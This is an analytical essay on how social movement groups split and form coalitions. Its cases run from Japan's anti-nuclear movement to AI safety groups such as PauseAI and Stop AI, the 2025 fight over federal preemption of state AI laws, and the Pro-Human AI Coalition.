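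In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. The Socialists opposed tests by any nation, but the Communists held that a socialist country tested in self-defence and that its tests were not comparable with America's. *History of Hiroshima*, a newspaper series (Okahata, 1995), describes how this argument wrecked the 1962 conference. Gensuikyo's executives resigned the following March, and local chapters led by Hiroshima's decided to rescue the 1963 conference themselves. The man who ran the chapter in neighbouring Yamaguchi said that Socialists and Communists there got on perfectly well.

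At the end of July 1963, Washington, London and Moscow agreed on a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Socialists welcomed it, while the Communists called it an illusion. The Hiroshima organisers nevertheless produced a text. For *My Life*, Nishimoto (2013) interviewed Makoto Kitanishi, a political scientist who helped run the conference and had doubts about the treaty. Kitanishi recalled that the organisers replaced the disputed phrase with a clumsier one opposing "any kind of nuclear test of any nation" and added some praise for the treaty. He disliked the result but accepted it.

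The Socialists and Sohyo boycotted the conference anyway. They decided to do so just before it opened on the evening of 5 August, without telling the organisers, and Sohyo's stewards disappeared from the park. Ichiro Moritaki, a leader of the Hiroshima chapter, read out the compromise text to a now largely Communist audience, some of whom booed. The next day 7,000 supporters of the Socialists and Sohyo held their own rally. In 1965 they founded the Japan Congress against A- and H-Bombs, or Gensuikin.

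Kitanishi thought that Sohyo had stayed away because it couldn't bring as many people as the Communists and feared that the conference would overturn its position. He had stayed at the conference, so he was judging the motives of people who had walked out. But Okahata also reports that the Communists easily won a race to fill the seats, and that the organisers refused a proposal from the Socialist side to cut the conference to a single day with no separate meetings.

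The split also hurt survivors of the bombings. One of them, Akihiro Takahashi, had planned to speak against tests by any nation at the 1963 conference, but officials altered his speech until he thought it empty. The survivors' organisation in Hiroshima broke in two in 1964, and both halves still used the same name sixty years later. Okahata blames the split for a long stagnation in which ordinary citizens drifted away. This is probably partly right, though Kitanishi remembered the public being far more worried about nuclear weapons in 1955 than in 1963. The quarrel also puzzled foreigners such as Gene LaRocque, a retired American admiral, who asked one Gensuikyo official whether the Japanese were trying to ban nuclear weapons or just squabbling.

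Contact resumed in 1977 through a Buddhist order, Nipponzan Myohoji, which had urged the two sides to talk. Moritaki, by then chair of Gensuikin, and Nobuo Kusano, the pathologist who led Gensuikyo, met in a Tokyo hotel on 18 May for the first time in 14 years. Kusano had already got a Communist Party official to say that Gensuikyo was a public body and not a branch of the party, which made it hard for the official to object to a popular reunion. According to Okahata, the two men first agreed to reject every use of the atom, including nuclear power. The next day they narrowed this to nuclear weapons and promised to unite the two organisations by the end of the year.

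The organisations never united, but they held joint conferences from 1977 to 1985. The original dispute ended in 1980. That summer, according to Honda's (2003) history of Japan's nuclear politics, *日本の原子力政治過程（４）*, Gensuikyo came out against Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests as well as American ones. Its Hiroshima and Nagasaki chapters had asked for the change, and increasingly influential citizens' groups favoured it. Gensuikyo had also moved closer to Gensuikin's opposition to nuclear power.

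Yet the two organisations were drifting apart. The Socialists were negotiating with a centrist party to form a government without the Communists, and the unions were arguing about a merger of their own. The 1980 joint conference would not have been organised without women's, youth, consumer, religious and survivors' groups. Gensuikyo resumed its own separate conference the same year, and Honda dates the end of any prospect of a merger to that decision. In 1984 Gensuikyo forced out Yoshikiyo Yoshida, an official who had worked for reunion, for helping its "enemy", Gensuikin. Kusano resigned that year under threat of censure, and the joint conferences ended in 1986.

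Leaders of both organisations in Hiroshima told Shimotaka in 2024 that they would rather act together where they can than merge. Nuclear power also divided Gensuikin, a union confederation and a third anti-nuclear group, which had shared a Hiroshima conference from 2005 but held separate conferences after the Fukushima accident, as Fujimura and Nozaki (2013) reported in *Split in peace groups, over nuclear energy, leads to three separate rallies*.

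### The pause letter and the researchers it cited

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in March 2023, its letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), four experts whose work the letter cited had raised concerns about it. Mitchell said the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters and ignored harms already under way. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation claimed the author's support only for the sentence it was attached to, and that people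 should take both present and future risks seriously.

The researchers who wrote the 2021 paper also published a statement. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but rejected its account of the problem. They argued that the harm came from companies that exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power, and that talk of powerful digital minds made these companies' products sound more impressive than they were. In Benford's terms, the two sides disagreed about diagnosis and presentation but agreed on part of the remedy. Another issue was the letter's association with Elon Musk, who had signed it and whose foundation had been the institute's main funder.

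Relations between campaigns have improved more than relations between the people who quarrelled. PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march together in London in 2026, and nothing comparable happened in 2023. But in *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna still argued that predictions of doom and promises of utopia are two versions of the same hype.

The philosopher Émile Torres and Gebru published a paper in 2024 that traced the ideas behind much AI safety work back to eugenics. Torres has since appeared on Stop AI's podcast and worn its T-shirt, and Transformer counts Torres among the group's most prominent supporters. A critic of the AI safety field thus supports one of its most drastic demands, a permanent ban on AI development. Stop AI's hostility to effective altruism and the AI companies probably made this easier. People who were on opposite sides in 2023 can evidently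 support the same demand, but a few cases like this don't mean the two sides have reconciled.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, parted from PauseAI over civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). PauseAI has also given a milder account, in which the pair left and founded their own group after its leaders did not allow them to take illegal direct action.

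Stop AI holds that AI companies threaten everyone's life and that peaceful lawbreaking is a proportionate way to slow them down. Reichstadter had used such methods long before he worked on AI. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. PauseAI's rule would have meant giving up the method he knew best. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, rejects the idea that its protests make violence more likely, and told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to it.

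Transformer reports that PauseAI organised a protest in 2024 with Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, which could still be true if the protest took place before Stop AI existed. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, the year Kirchner reportedly renounced nonviolence. Their departure has not settled the dispute, because Stop AI still defends civil disobedience.

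### Do small differences cause the bitterest quarrels?

Sigmund Freud used the phrase "the narcissism of small differences" to describe how neighbouring peoples with nearly everything in common, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese, mock each other most. People often say the same of political movements, and Stop AI's choice of targets looks like good evidence for it. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. In April another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophe. Stop AI has also attacked the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants to stop the race to build it.

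But the speaker at the conference, Neil Buddy Shah, chaired the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Stop AI sees anyone who helps govern an AI company as an opponent, whatever that person fears in private, even though the difference between them can look small to outsiders.

The historical cases mostly count against the claim that groups quarrel most bitterly over small differences. The American suffragists split over a major issue, whether to support votes for Black men, and merged once their programmes had grown alike. Japan's anti-nuclear movement quarrelled in 1963 over a superpower's nuclear tests. In 1979, as Gensuikyo and Gensuikin drew closer, the main conflict over their joint conference was between Gensuikyo and Domei, a moderate union federation much further from it politically. The researchers who rejected the pause letter disagreed profoundly with its sponsors and were as scathing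 as anyone in these cases.

People remember these cases because the groups quarrelled, so the cases can't show how often similar groups get on. Very different groups also tend to avoid each other, and may have had no quarrels only because they never had to agree on anything. A fair test would compare pairs of groups that had to share something, such as a conference or a demonstration, to see whether the more similar pairs fell out more often.

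Until someone does that, Zald and McCarthy's explanation that similar groups compete for the same supporters is more plausible. Outsiders also confuse similar groups, so a narrow difference over tactics matters more to PauseAI when it is with Stop AI than it would if it were with a trade union. Similar groups might therefore quarrel less if they made themselves easier to tell apart, even without resolving any of their disagreements.

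### What a boycott protects

A group that cites a principle for refusing to meet or sign may be sincere, but it may also be protecting its reputation or trying not to lose supporters or votes to a rival. These motives suggest different ways to end the refusal, so it is possible to look for evidence of each.

| What the group is protecting | What should end the refusal | What it may accept meanwhile |
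|---|---|---|
| A principle | The other side concedes the disputed point | Open cooperation on subjects where the point does not arise |
| A reputation | The other group becomes respectable, or puts distance between itself and whatever caused the trouble | Private contact |
| A supporter base | A guarantee that the rival cannot outvote it or take its members | Meetings with equal seats, or events with no votes |

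By this standard, Sohyo's boycott in 1963 was at least partly about who had the votes. Sohyo already had a text that opposed tests by any nation, and the shorter conference its side proposed would have given the Communists fewer chances to use their majority. But concern about votes is hard to separate from concern about principle. After the walkout the Communists did control the conference, and the final resolution strongly opposed American imperialism. The Socialists could reasonably have said that the principle agreed on the first evening was worth little if they were going to lose the final vote.

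The evidence from 1980 is clearer. Gensuikyo conceded the point over which the Socialists had walked out, but the organisations still moved apart as their parties and unions fell out, so the principle could not have been what kept them separate by then. The local chapters in Yamaguchi had worked together in 1963 while their national leaders fought over the same principle, which suggests that the principle alone did not make cooperation impossible.

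Domei's conduct in 1979 looks more like an attempt to protect its supporter base. It threatened to stay away from the joint conference if nuclear power was on the agenda. Its unions represented power company employees, so a declaration against nuclear power would have gone against its own members' jobs. The other participants kept Domei in the conference by moving the subject to a discussion that would reach no conclusions. Domei may also have sincerely believed in nuclear power, but it was willing to meet with opponents of nuclear power as long as no statement was issued in its name.

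The researchers cited in the pause letter said publicly which of the other side's proposals they supported. Groups protecting only their image seldom do that, which suggests the researchers objected on principle. But they also had reputations to protect, because the letter had used their work to support claims they rejected. The Future of Life Institute could test their motive by offering them a text with only the shared proposals and no mention of future digital minds. If they signed it, the content had been the obstacle, but if they agreed with every word and still refused, the problem would be the institute or its donors.

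The evidence is mixed on whether PauseAI objects only to lawbreaking or is also protecting its name. It has a written ban on illegal action and lost two committed activists by enforcing it. Yet it marched with Pull the Plug, whose members disrupt industry events, so it does not refuse everyone who uses confrontational tactics. That comparison is imperfect, because interrupting a dinner may break no law and because PauseAI US, which expelled Stop AI's founders, is a separate organisation from the PauseAI groups in Europe. A better test is whether a PauseAI group would march alongside Stop AI at a lawful protest run by somebody else, such as the "Stop the AI Race" march that Stop AI joined in San Francisco in March 2026. A group that objects only to lawbreaking could attend, so staying away to avoid being photographed with Stop AI's banner would show that it was protecting its name.

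## Judging whether conditions favour agreement

Someone who knows why two groups keep apart still has to judge whether they would work together if asked now. Sociologists have mostly studied this through coalitions that did form. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, reviewed research on movements ranging from trade unions to neo-Nazis and identified five factors that affect whether coalitions form: social ties between groups, the way each group is organised, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. A coalition often needs two or more of these to form.

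### The five factors

A group is more likely to join a coalition if its people already know the people running it. In Van Dyke and McCammon's collection *Strategic alliances* (2010), Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer studied Win Without War, a coalition of American organisations that opposed the war in Iraq. They traced the social connections of five key activists and the organisations' past joint work, and found that these explained which groups had joined. But they worked backwards from the finished coalition. Five well-connected activists must also have known people in organisations that stayed out, so social ties may better explain which groups the activists asked than which ones agreed.

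A case in which no coalition formed gives stronger support. When day care workers in Berlin went on strike, feminist organisations never joined them. According to Myra Marx Ferree and Silke Roth, who studied the strike, the feminists were busy with other issues and did not see this one as theirs. The two movements had no bridge builders, people with ties to several organisations who can share information and build trust between them, so nobody inside the feminist groups argued for the strikers.

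How a group is organised affects how easily it can take part. Shaffer (2000), in *Coalition work among environmental groups*, surveyed leaders of environmental groups and found that groups with professional leaders were more likely to work in coalitions. A group with a clear division of labour can send one person to a meeting, while a group that makes every decision collectively may have to take each draft back to its members. The range of a group's interests also matters. Van Dyke's study of 60 years of protest on American campuses found that organisations with several causes, such as Students for a Democratic Society, helped bring the others together.

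Similar ideologies make cooperation easier, and groups can sometimes make theirs more similar. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, at first stayed apart because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell found that the two groups began to cooperate once suffragists put more emphasis on women's special knowledge and its value in politics. Some beliefs are harder to overcome, even when groups share them. In the early 1970s many American women's organisations believed that people should campaign only on their own behalf, which kept them from forming coalitions across racial lines.

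Both unfavourable and favourable political conditions can lead groups to work together. Poloni-Staudinger's *Why Cooperate?* (2009), which analysed nearly 25 years of activity by environmental groups in Britain, France and Germany, found that they cooperated more when the political system was closed to them and less when it was open. Other researchers, however, have found more coalitions when political opportunities increase. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1986 study of the American pro-choice movement found that abortion rights organisations worked together both when they faced a threat, such as cuts to public funding for poor women's abortions, and when they had an opening, such as states loosening their abortion laws.

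Staggenborg's explanation is that supporters give more when there is something to win or lose, so groups compete less for funds just as they gain an urgent reason to act. If so, a quiet period is the worst time to propose a coalition. This explanation may also fit Poloni-Staudinger's finding. A minister who will see any environmental group gives each one an opportunity it can use alone, whereas groups can make better use of a vote in a legislature by working together.

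An opening can also create a need for partners by drawing a group into a new political venue. *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation* (2023), which examines abortion rights groups before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, argues that a group making such a move lacks the resources it needs there and looks for an organisation that has them. For example, a protest group that decided to go to court would need lawyers.

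Resources also matter outside such moments. Korean immigrants and African Americans in Los Angeles formed a coalition partly because the immigrants had more money while the Black community had more skilled activists and contacts. But large differences can make a partnership risky. To win support from international organisations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International, the Ogoni people of the Niger Delta played down their main aim, indigenous rights and autonomy, and talked more about pollution and economic exploitation.

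### Which combinations are enough

McCammon and Van Dyke used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of factors in the results of earlier studies. Their meta-analysis also appeared in *Strategic alliances*. Rubinson and Ragin (2025) explain in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* that the method uses Boolean algebra and fuzzy sets to formalise the comparisons researchers make between a few closely studied cases.

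In its simplest form, the researcher records whether each condition was present in each case and whether the outcome occurred. Fuzzy sets allow for a condition that was only partly present. The researcher then looks for conditions that are necessary, meaning that the outcome never occurs without them, and for combinations that are sufficient, meaning that the outcome always follows. A correlation would show only that two things tend to go together. Five invented cases are enough to demonstrate the logic:

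| Shared ideology | Spare resources | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Coalition |
| Yes | Yes | No | Coalition |
| Yes | No | Yes | Coalition |
| Yes | No | No | No coalition |
| No | Yes | Yes | No coalition |

The top two cases differ only in whether there was a threat, and both produced a coalition. Shared ideology and spare resources are therefore sufficient together, with or without a threat. By the same reasoning, shared ideology and a threat are sufficient without spare resources. Every coalition in the table had a shared ideology, so it is necessary here, but the fourth case shows that it is not sufficient alone. Three possible combinations do not appear in the table. If groups with different ideologies formed a coalition under one of them, shared ideology would no longer be a necessary condition.

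In studies of real coalitions, McCammon and Van Dyke found that plentiful resources together with compatible ideologies were often integral to a coalition. Compatible ideology was a critical condition and was sometimes sufficient alone. Because it was sufficient in some settings but not others, its effect must also depend on something else about the setting.

The method also depends on the studies it draws on. Researchers looked for different things, so an article that doesn't mention money may describe a coalition that had plenty of it. They also usually study coalitions that formed, and studies of failures like the one in Berlin are rarer. A list of successes can show which conditions they shared, but researchers need failures to tell whether a combination of conditions was enough.

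### Different reasons for the same demand

Haydu (2012), in *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, examined a coalition that does not fit this picture, the American campaign against adulterated food. Western farmers in the Farmers' Alliance blamed big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food gave people diseased appetites that led them to drink. The National Consumers' League thought that women should take up the issue because they protected the household. These groups acted together politically without ever agreeing on one account of the problem. Haydu argues that their differences broadened the coalition and helped it win the Food and Drug Act of 1906. Women's groups acted as brokers, explaining the issue to each audience in its own terms.

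The pure food campaign is good evidence that groups can cooperate for years while giving different reasons, but weaker evidence that the variety of reasons got the law passed. Congress considered several pure food bills in the 1890s and early 1900s and passed none. It acted after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of the meat industry.

Van Dyke and Amos try to reconcile Haydu's finding with the rest by looking at how closely the groups worked together. Organisations that only lend their names to a campaign need to agree on little. But if their staff meet and plan events together, they have to choose slogans, speakers and tactics, and each choice can reopen an old argument. For example, conflicts over strategy and framing made it harder for a formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands to mobilise people.

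This is plausible, but Van Dyke and Amos reached it by comparing separate studies that did not all measure closeness on the same scale. Another possible explanation is the pure food groups' agreement about what to do, despite their disagreement about what was wrong. Benford would call this a diagnostic dispute without a prognostic one. ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a literature scan that used AI tools to help find and summarise articles, reports the reverse as the usual pattern, with coalition members sharing basic values but sometimes disagreeing about the means. If a shared remedy can substitute for shared values, groups with different reasons could work quite closely as long as the demand stayed the same.

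The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI groups. Suppose one group wants data centres to stop expanding because of their water use and another wants the same because it fears superintelligence. If how closely the groups work together matters more, they should get on while they are only signing letters and begin to quarrel when they share an office. If agreement on the remedy matters more, they could share an office until someone proposed a data centre that used no water, which would meet the first group's objection but not the second's.

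### Fear for survival

Zald and McCarthy expected groups to compete harder when money ran short, and Staggenborg found that scarcity made them concentrate on their own survival. *United in fear* (Hanegraaff and Pritoni, 2019) suggests that scarcity can instead encourage groups to cooperate. It uses a survey of around 3,000 interest groups in Belgium, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Sweden, and at the institutions of the European Union. The groups reported how often they had helped to establish a coalition in the past year, how severely falling funding threatened their survival, and how their influence compared with that of their potential allies.

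Among groups that were very afraid of closing for lack of funds, 38% formed coalitions at least once every three months, compared with 24% of those less worried. Similarly, 30% of groups that thought themselves less influential than their allies formed coalitions more than once every three months, compared with 15% of those that thought themselves stronger. Both relationships held after Hanegraaff and Pritoni controlled for a group's type, budget, professionalism and country. They conclude that coalitions mainly protect weak groups, since a strong group can lobby alone and keep all the credit.

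The effects are modest. On a five-point scale of how often groups form coalitions, the predicted score rises from 2.05 for a group with no fear of closing to about 2.33 for one with a great deal. The survey also took place at one point in time, so joining coalitions could be what affects groups' fear of closing. Hanegraaff and Pritoni note that a group in a coalition cannot claim sole credit for a success, and a group without credit may find it harder to raise money. Still, two earlier studies also found that groups facing more competition formed more coalitions, which surprised the researchers.

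Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish being poor from being afraid. Hanegraaff and Pritoni found that richer groups also joined more coalitions, although the effect of budget roughly halved once they accounted for fear and perceived weakness. An organisation with forty staff and a large grant about to expire has people to send to meetings and a strong reason to send them. A volunteer group with no money or prospect of any may lack both the people and the reason.

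The kind of cooperation may explain more of the conflict. In the same survey, 71% of groups had produced joint statements or position papers with others, but only 22% had raised funds together and 20% had swapped lists of supporters. A frightened group might sign more joint letters while guarding its donors more closely, in which case Zald and McCarthy and the European survey would both be right. The survey can't confirm this because its main analysis combines all kinds of coalitions. It also doesn't cover the United States, where groups deal with government differently and where most of the studies that identify scarcity as a problem were done. The disagreement over scarcity is therefore less settled than the one over ideology.

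For a group like PauseAI, which expected in 2026 to have only a few months' money, whether joint action is practical depends on what a proposed partner wants. Signing a letter costs almost nothing and might bring the group to the attention of new donors. A year-long campaign would need staff it might not be able to pay.

### The fight over state AI laws

American groups have faced a shared threat since 2025. In May of that year, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Using a national law to override or block state laws on the same subject is called preemption. Congress had passed little AI regulation of its own, so the clause threatened nearly every group that had won or wanted a state law.

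Demand Progress, a progressive campaign organisation, drafted a letter against the clause, and 141 organisations signed it. The signatories included the Southern Poverty Law Center, which works on civil rights, the Economic Policy Institute, which studies wages and jobs, and the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company. The letter warned that companies could escape responsibility even for harm they could have foreseen. Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation also fought the clause, as did Encode, which had co-sponsored a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress separately, and so did 17 Republican governors.

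On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The opponents had less support than that margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a five-year compromise and then abandoned it, saying it did too little to protect children and artists. The clause was then certain to fail, and even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. The governors' opposition may have mattered more to Republican senators than a letter drafted by progressives.

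The pure food campaign Haydu studied is a good comparison. The opponents had different reasons for wanting state laws, and often wanted different laws, but they only had to agree that Congress should drop one clause. It is easier to assemble a coalition to block something than to write a law, because the members can put off deciding what they want instead. This makes the episode an easy test of whether AI groups can cooperate. Taking part also required little of most participants, who were signing letters or lobbying in their own names.

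Many of the same organisations campaigned again that autumn, when Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general also objected, and the leaders left it out. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for proposals for a national law that would override many state laws but spare those on child safety. The White House sent Congress a framework along those lines in March 2026.

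A bill that exempts child safety tests the opponents' unity more than the ten-year ban did. A child-safety organisation could accept the bill and keep most of what it had campaigned for, while a group worried about superintelligence would lose the state laws on the most powerful systems. Signing a second letter shows that groups still dislike preemption, but a group would show commitment to its allies only if it turned down an offer that met its own demands because their demands were left out.

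### An AI safety group and a union

The five factors can serve as a checklist for a particular pair of groups, such as PauseAI US and the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union that went on strike in 2023. The contract the union won stops studios from making writers use AI, but lets writers use it if the studio agrees.

| Factor | What to find out | PauseAI US and the Writers Guild |
|---|---|---|
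| Social ties | Does anyone have the trust of both? | A screenwriter who volunteers for PauseAI US would be the obvious person to start with |
| Organisation | Can each send someone with authority to agree? | Probably. Both have formal leaders, though the union must answer to its members |
| Ideology and identity | Do they want compatible things? | Only in part. The union has accepted limited use of AI at work, while PauseAI US wants to halt development of the most powerful systems |
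| Political environment | Do they face the same threat or opening? | Yes, if a national law would override state AI laws that both support |
| Resources | Can each afford it, and does each have something the other lacks? | The union has dues, staff and lawyers. PauseAI US has volunteers and works full time on AI policy |

The conditions in the table favour a joint letter against preemption, which would require no agreement about a pause. A joint campaign for a treaty looks much less likely, because the union would have to spend members' dues on a demand that goes well beyond their contracts, alongside an organisation with far less money.

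Past alliances between unions and environmentalists suggest what might help or hinder further cooperation between unions and PauseAI US. In the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, which lasted ten years, the partners gradually took up issues on which they had previously had no position. But the network relied on unions for staff and communications, and the decline of that support contributed to its collapse. In other alliances, community groups left representing workers to the unions, which made it easier to keep working together. PauseAI US could do the same by staying out of contract negotiations. The United States handles labour and environmental policy separately, which has discouraged the two movements from working together. The same could happen if officials treated jobs and AI safety as unrelated subjects.

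A checklist like this doesn't show whether one trusted screenwriter makes up for a deep disagreement about a pause, or how severe a threat has to be before the disagreement stops mattering. ORS Impact warns that no set of factors guarantees a coalition and that a coalition does not need all of them. Conditions that help a coalition form also don't guarantee that it will win. Hanegraaff and Pritoni report that most studies of lobbying find that coalitions have no effect on policy or a negative one, though researchers who study protest movements have found that broad coalitions do better.

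The factors also describe the two groups at only one point in time. Suppose the studios offered writers much stronger AI terms in the next contract talks, and the union then lost interest in outside allies. Someone who filled in the table a week earlier could not have predicted this change.

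## Choosing a form of cooperation

PauseAI US and the Writers Guild could probably agree on a letter against preemption within a few weeks. A shared office would take much longer to set up and give them far more to argue about. Groups that want to cooperate therefore have to decide how closely to do so. The four main forms are a domain agreement without a joint name, an event coalition, a standing coalition with its own staff and steering group, and a merger.

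| Form | Main cost | What the groups must agree on | Who decides | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain agreement | The work that each group leaves to another | Who does what | Each group, for itself | It takes up the other's work, or stops doing its own |
| Event coalition | Staff time, shared credit, and blame for what partners do on the day | One demand, and rules of behaviour for the event | A planning committee from the member groups | It stays away, or skips the next event |
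| Standing coalition | Salaries, meetings and repeated compromises | Long-term aims, and a way to settle disputes | Staff from day to day, the steering group on larger questions | It resigns, and may have to explain why in public |
| Merger | Each group's name, leadership and independence | Nearly everything, including who will lead | A single board | People can resign, but must start again from nothing |

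The forms can overlap. A standing coalition may organise a march that other groups join for the day, and its members may divide the lobbying among themselves.

### Dividing the work

Zald and McCarthy expect groups to reach domain agreements more easily when they specialise in different things. A legal organisation has skills that a protest group would find expensive to copy. It also rarely has strong ties to ordinary supporters, so it is unlikely to take the protest group's members. Two groups that both organise marches have less to offer each other and compete for the same marchers.

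Zald and McCarthy's main example is the Freedom Rides of 1961. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) sent Black and white volunteers through the American South on interstate buses to defy segregation, and police arrested many of them. CORE could find people willing to go to jail, while the NAACP had lawyers. Under what Zald and McCarthy describe as a clear agreement about who did what, the NAACP strained its resources to defend the riders wherever they were arrested. It did not have to send its own members on the buses or put its name on the rides.

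The case fits the hypothesis, but it also fits two others that Zald and McCarthy propose. They think shared members push groups to cooperate, and in some southern towns nearly everyone who belonged to one organisation also belonged to the other. They also expect cooperation when the authorities threaten the existence of several groups at once. The NAACP might have defended the riders for either reason. A better test would need two groups with different skills but no members or enemies in common.

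The hypothesis applies to AI groups only if their specialisms do not conflict. PauseAI leaves most policy drafting to ControlAI, which meets this condition because a demonstration can make a legislator more interested in a draft. Blockades and lobbying can conflict, because a legislator angry about a blockade may refuse to see the lobbyists. Stop AI would therefore probably find it easier to reach an agreement with defence lawyers than with ControlAI.

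A domain agreement is easy to make but also easy to break, because it is usually unwritten. Breaking it can harm people who had no part in making it. If the NAACP had stopped taking cases halfway through the Freedom Rides, the riders already in jail would have suffered most. Groups that depend on each other should at least agree on how much notice they will give before withdrawing.

### One event or several years

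In November 1999, unions, environmental groups, churches and students protested in Seattle against the World Trade Organization, which sets rules for international trade. More than 700 organisations took part in a week of forums, teach-ins and demonstrations. The unions held a large, conventional march, while other protesters blockaded streets without permits.

*Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) examines attempts to build coalitions for these protests, including failures, which researchers usually neglect. It focuses on event coalitions rather than enduring ones, which outlast the protest. Levi and Murphy found that groups needed common interests and a common way of presenting the issue, but that many who had both still did not become partners. Each organisation's representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and to convince the others that they would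 keep their promises and help resolve the inevitable tensions.

Promises matter so much because partners' plans depend on them. When Sohyo's stewards disappeared from the park in Hiroshima on the opening night of the 1963 conference, the organisers had no time to find others. In an enduring coalition, promises also have to survive changes of leader and budget. If a union lends two organisers for three years instead of for one march, its partners have to trust that the next union president will honour the arrangement. The point about enduring coalitions is inferred, because Levi and Murphy's evidence comes from the protests in one city.

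An event coalition can include groups with very little in common. Van Dyke and Amos describe a protest at the University of California, Merced, the day after Donald Trump's election in 2016. The participants included the Black Student Union, an organisation for undocumented students and the campus Bakery Club. The Bakery Club could protest for an afternoon without a position on immigration law, but it would need one if the coalition hired staff and began to lobby.

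Groups usually run marches through joint planning and temporary liaison committees, and Zald and McCarthy expect the leading organisation in a movement to contribute more than its share. A small group can therefore take part without contributing much, but it will find it hard to overrule the organisation paying for the event.

A standing coalition needs an agreement that will hold when new questions come up, and keeping the shared programme short can help achieve this. The Southern Conference for Human Welfare, founded in 1938, brought together people from organisations as different as the Baptist Church and the Communist Party. They agreed to repair the defects of American capitalism, raise living standards in the South and win elementary justice for Black Americans. The short programme made the alliance possible, but many people still accused the conference of being a Communist front.

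Keeping in touch also takes work. In the 1960s, activists in Northern Ireland had a coalition with supporters in the United States, who sometimes learned about their partners' protests from the newspaper. The coalition eventually collapsed, partly because communication was difficult. Email has made communication easier, but somebody still has to send the messages, which is one reason standing coalitions hire staff.

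A coalition's staff can change how its members behave. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, compared the umbrella organisations of three large peace campaigns. Paid professionals can weaken volunteer activism, replace it or make it easier, and he argued that they more typically do some combination of these than just one. A protest group's volunteers are most of what it has to offer, so it matters a great deal to the group whether a coalition's staff will train those volunteers or do their work for them.

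William Hathaway and David Meyer studied a looser arrangement among the organisations that lobbied for arms control in the 1980s. The campaign for a nuclear freeze organised a mass lobby of Congress and demonstrations across the United States, and also took part in elections, according to civilresistance.info, an online guide to research on protest. The lobbies cooperated but kept separate identities, which Hathaway and Meyer called cooperative differentiation. The groups presented a united front to politicians, while each told its own supporters what made it different.

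Zald and McCarthy had expected leaders to behave like this. Many organisations that recruited by post failed to renew more than half of their memberships each year. Their leaders often knew that members also supported similar groups, so it was risky to attack those groups or to let members forget what was special about their own. Cooperative differentiation addresses both risks. It should suit AI policy groups that need to make the same request to a legislator but raise money from separate donors. It works less well if the groups' messages to supporters contradict what they told the legislator, because those messages are rarely private.

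### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is an attempt at a large standing coalition. Project Liberty (2026) announced its launch on 15 September in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*. The coalition is a different project from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles that Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute in March 2026 in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

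The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists five co-founders. Frank McCourt founded Project Liberty, Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Max Henderson co-founded Ergo Impact. The other two, Tomicah Tillemann and Lara Galinsky, run the coalition as chief executive and executive director. Its more than 50 member organisations come from four continents and include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which fought preemption in 2025; AI Safety Asia; the AI Whistleblowers Initiative; and the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank.

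The coalition divides its work into five workstreams:

- coordinating policy efforts at state, national and international level
- designing an architecture for AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- helping countries other than the United States and China to coordinate their strategies
- developing campaigns with messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand and incentives for better AI products

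Separate workstreams allow a domain agreement inside the coalition, because a member can help with state laws without joining the other work. The workstreams may also bring old disagreements into the coalition. An organisation that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI would find it hard to help design a new AI architecture. The word "open" could also cause disagreement, since some people who work on AI safety fear that anyone could misuse a powerful model once its developer has released it.

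Five organisations make up the steering committee: Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute, Ergo Impact, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In describing how it works, the coalition does not explain how the committee votes, how organisations join or leave, what the budget is or who pays the staff.

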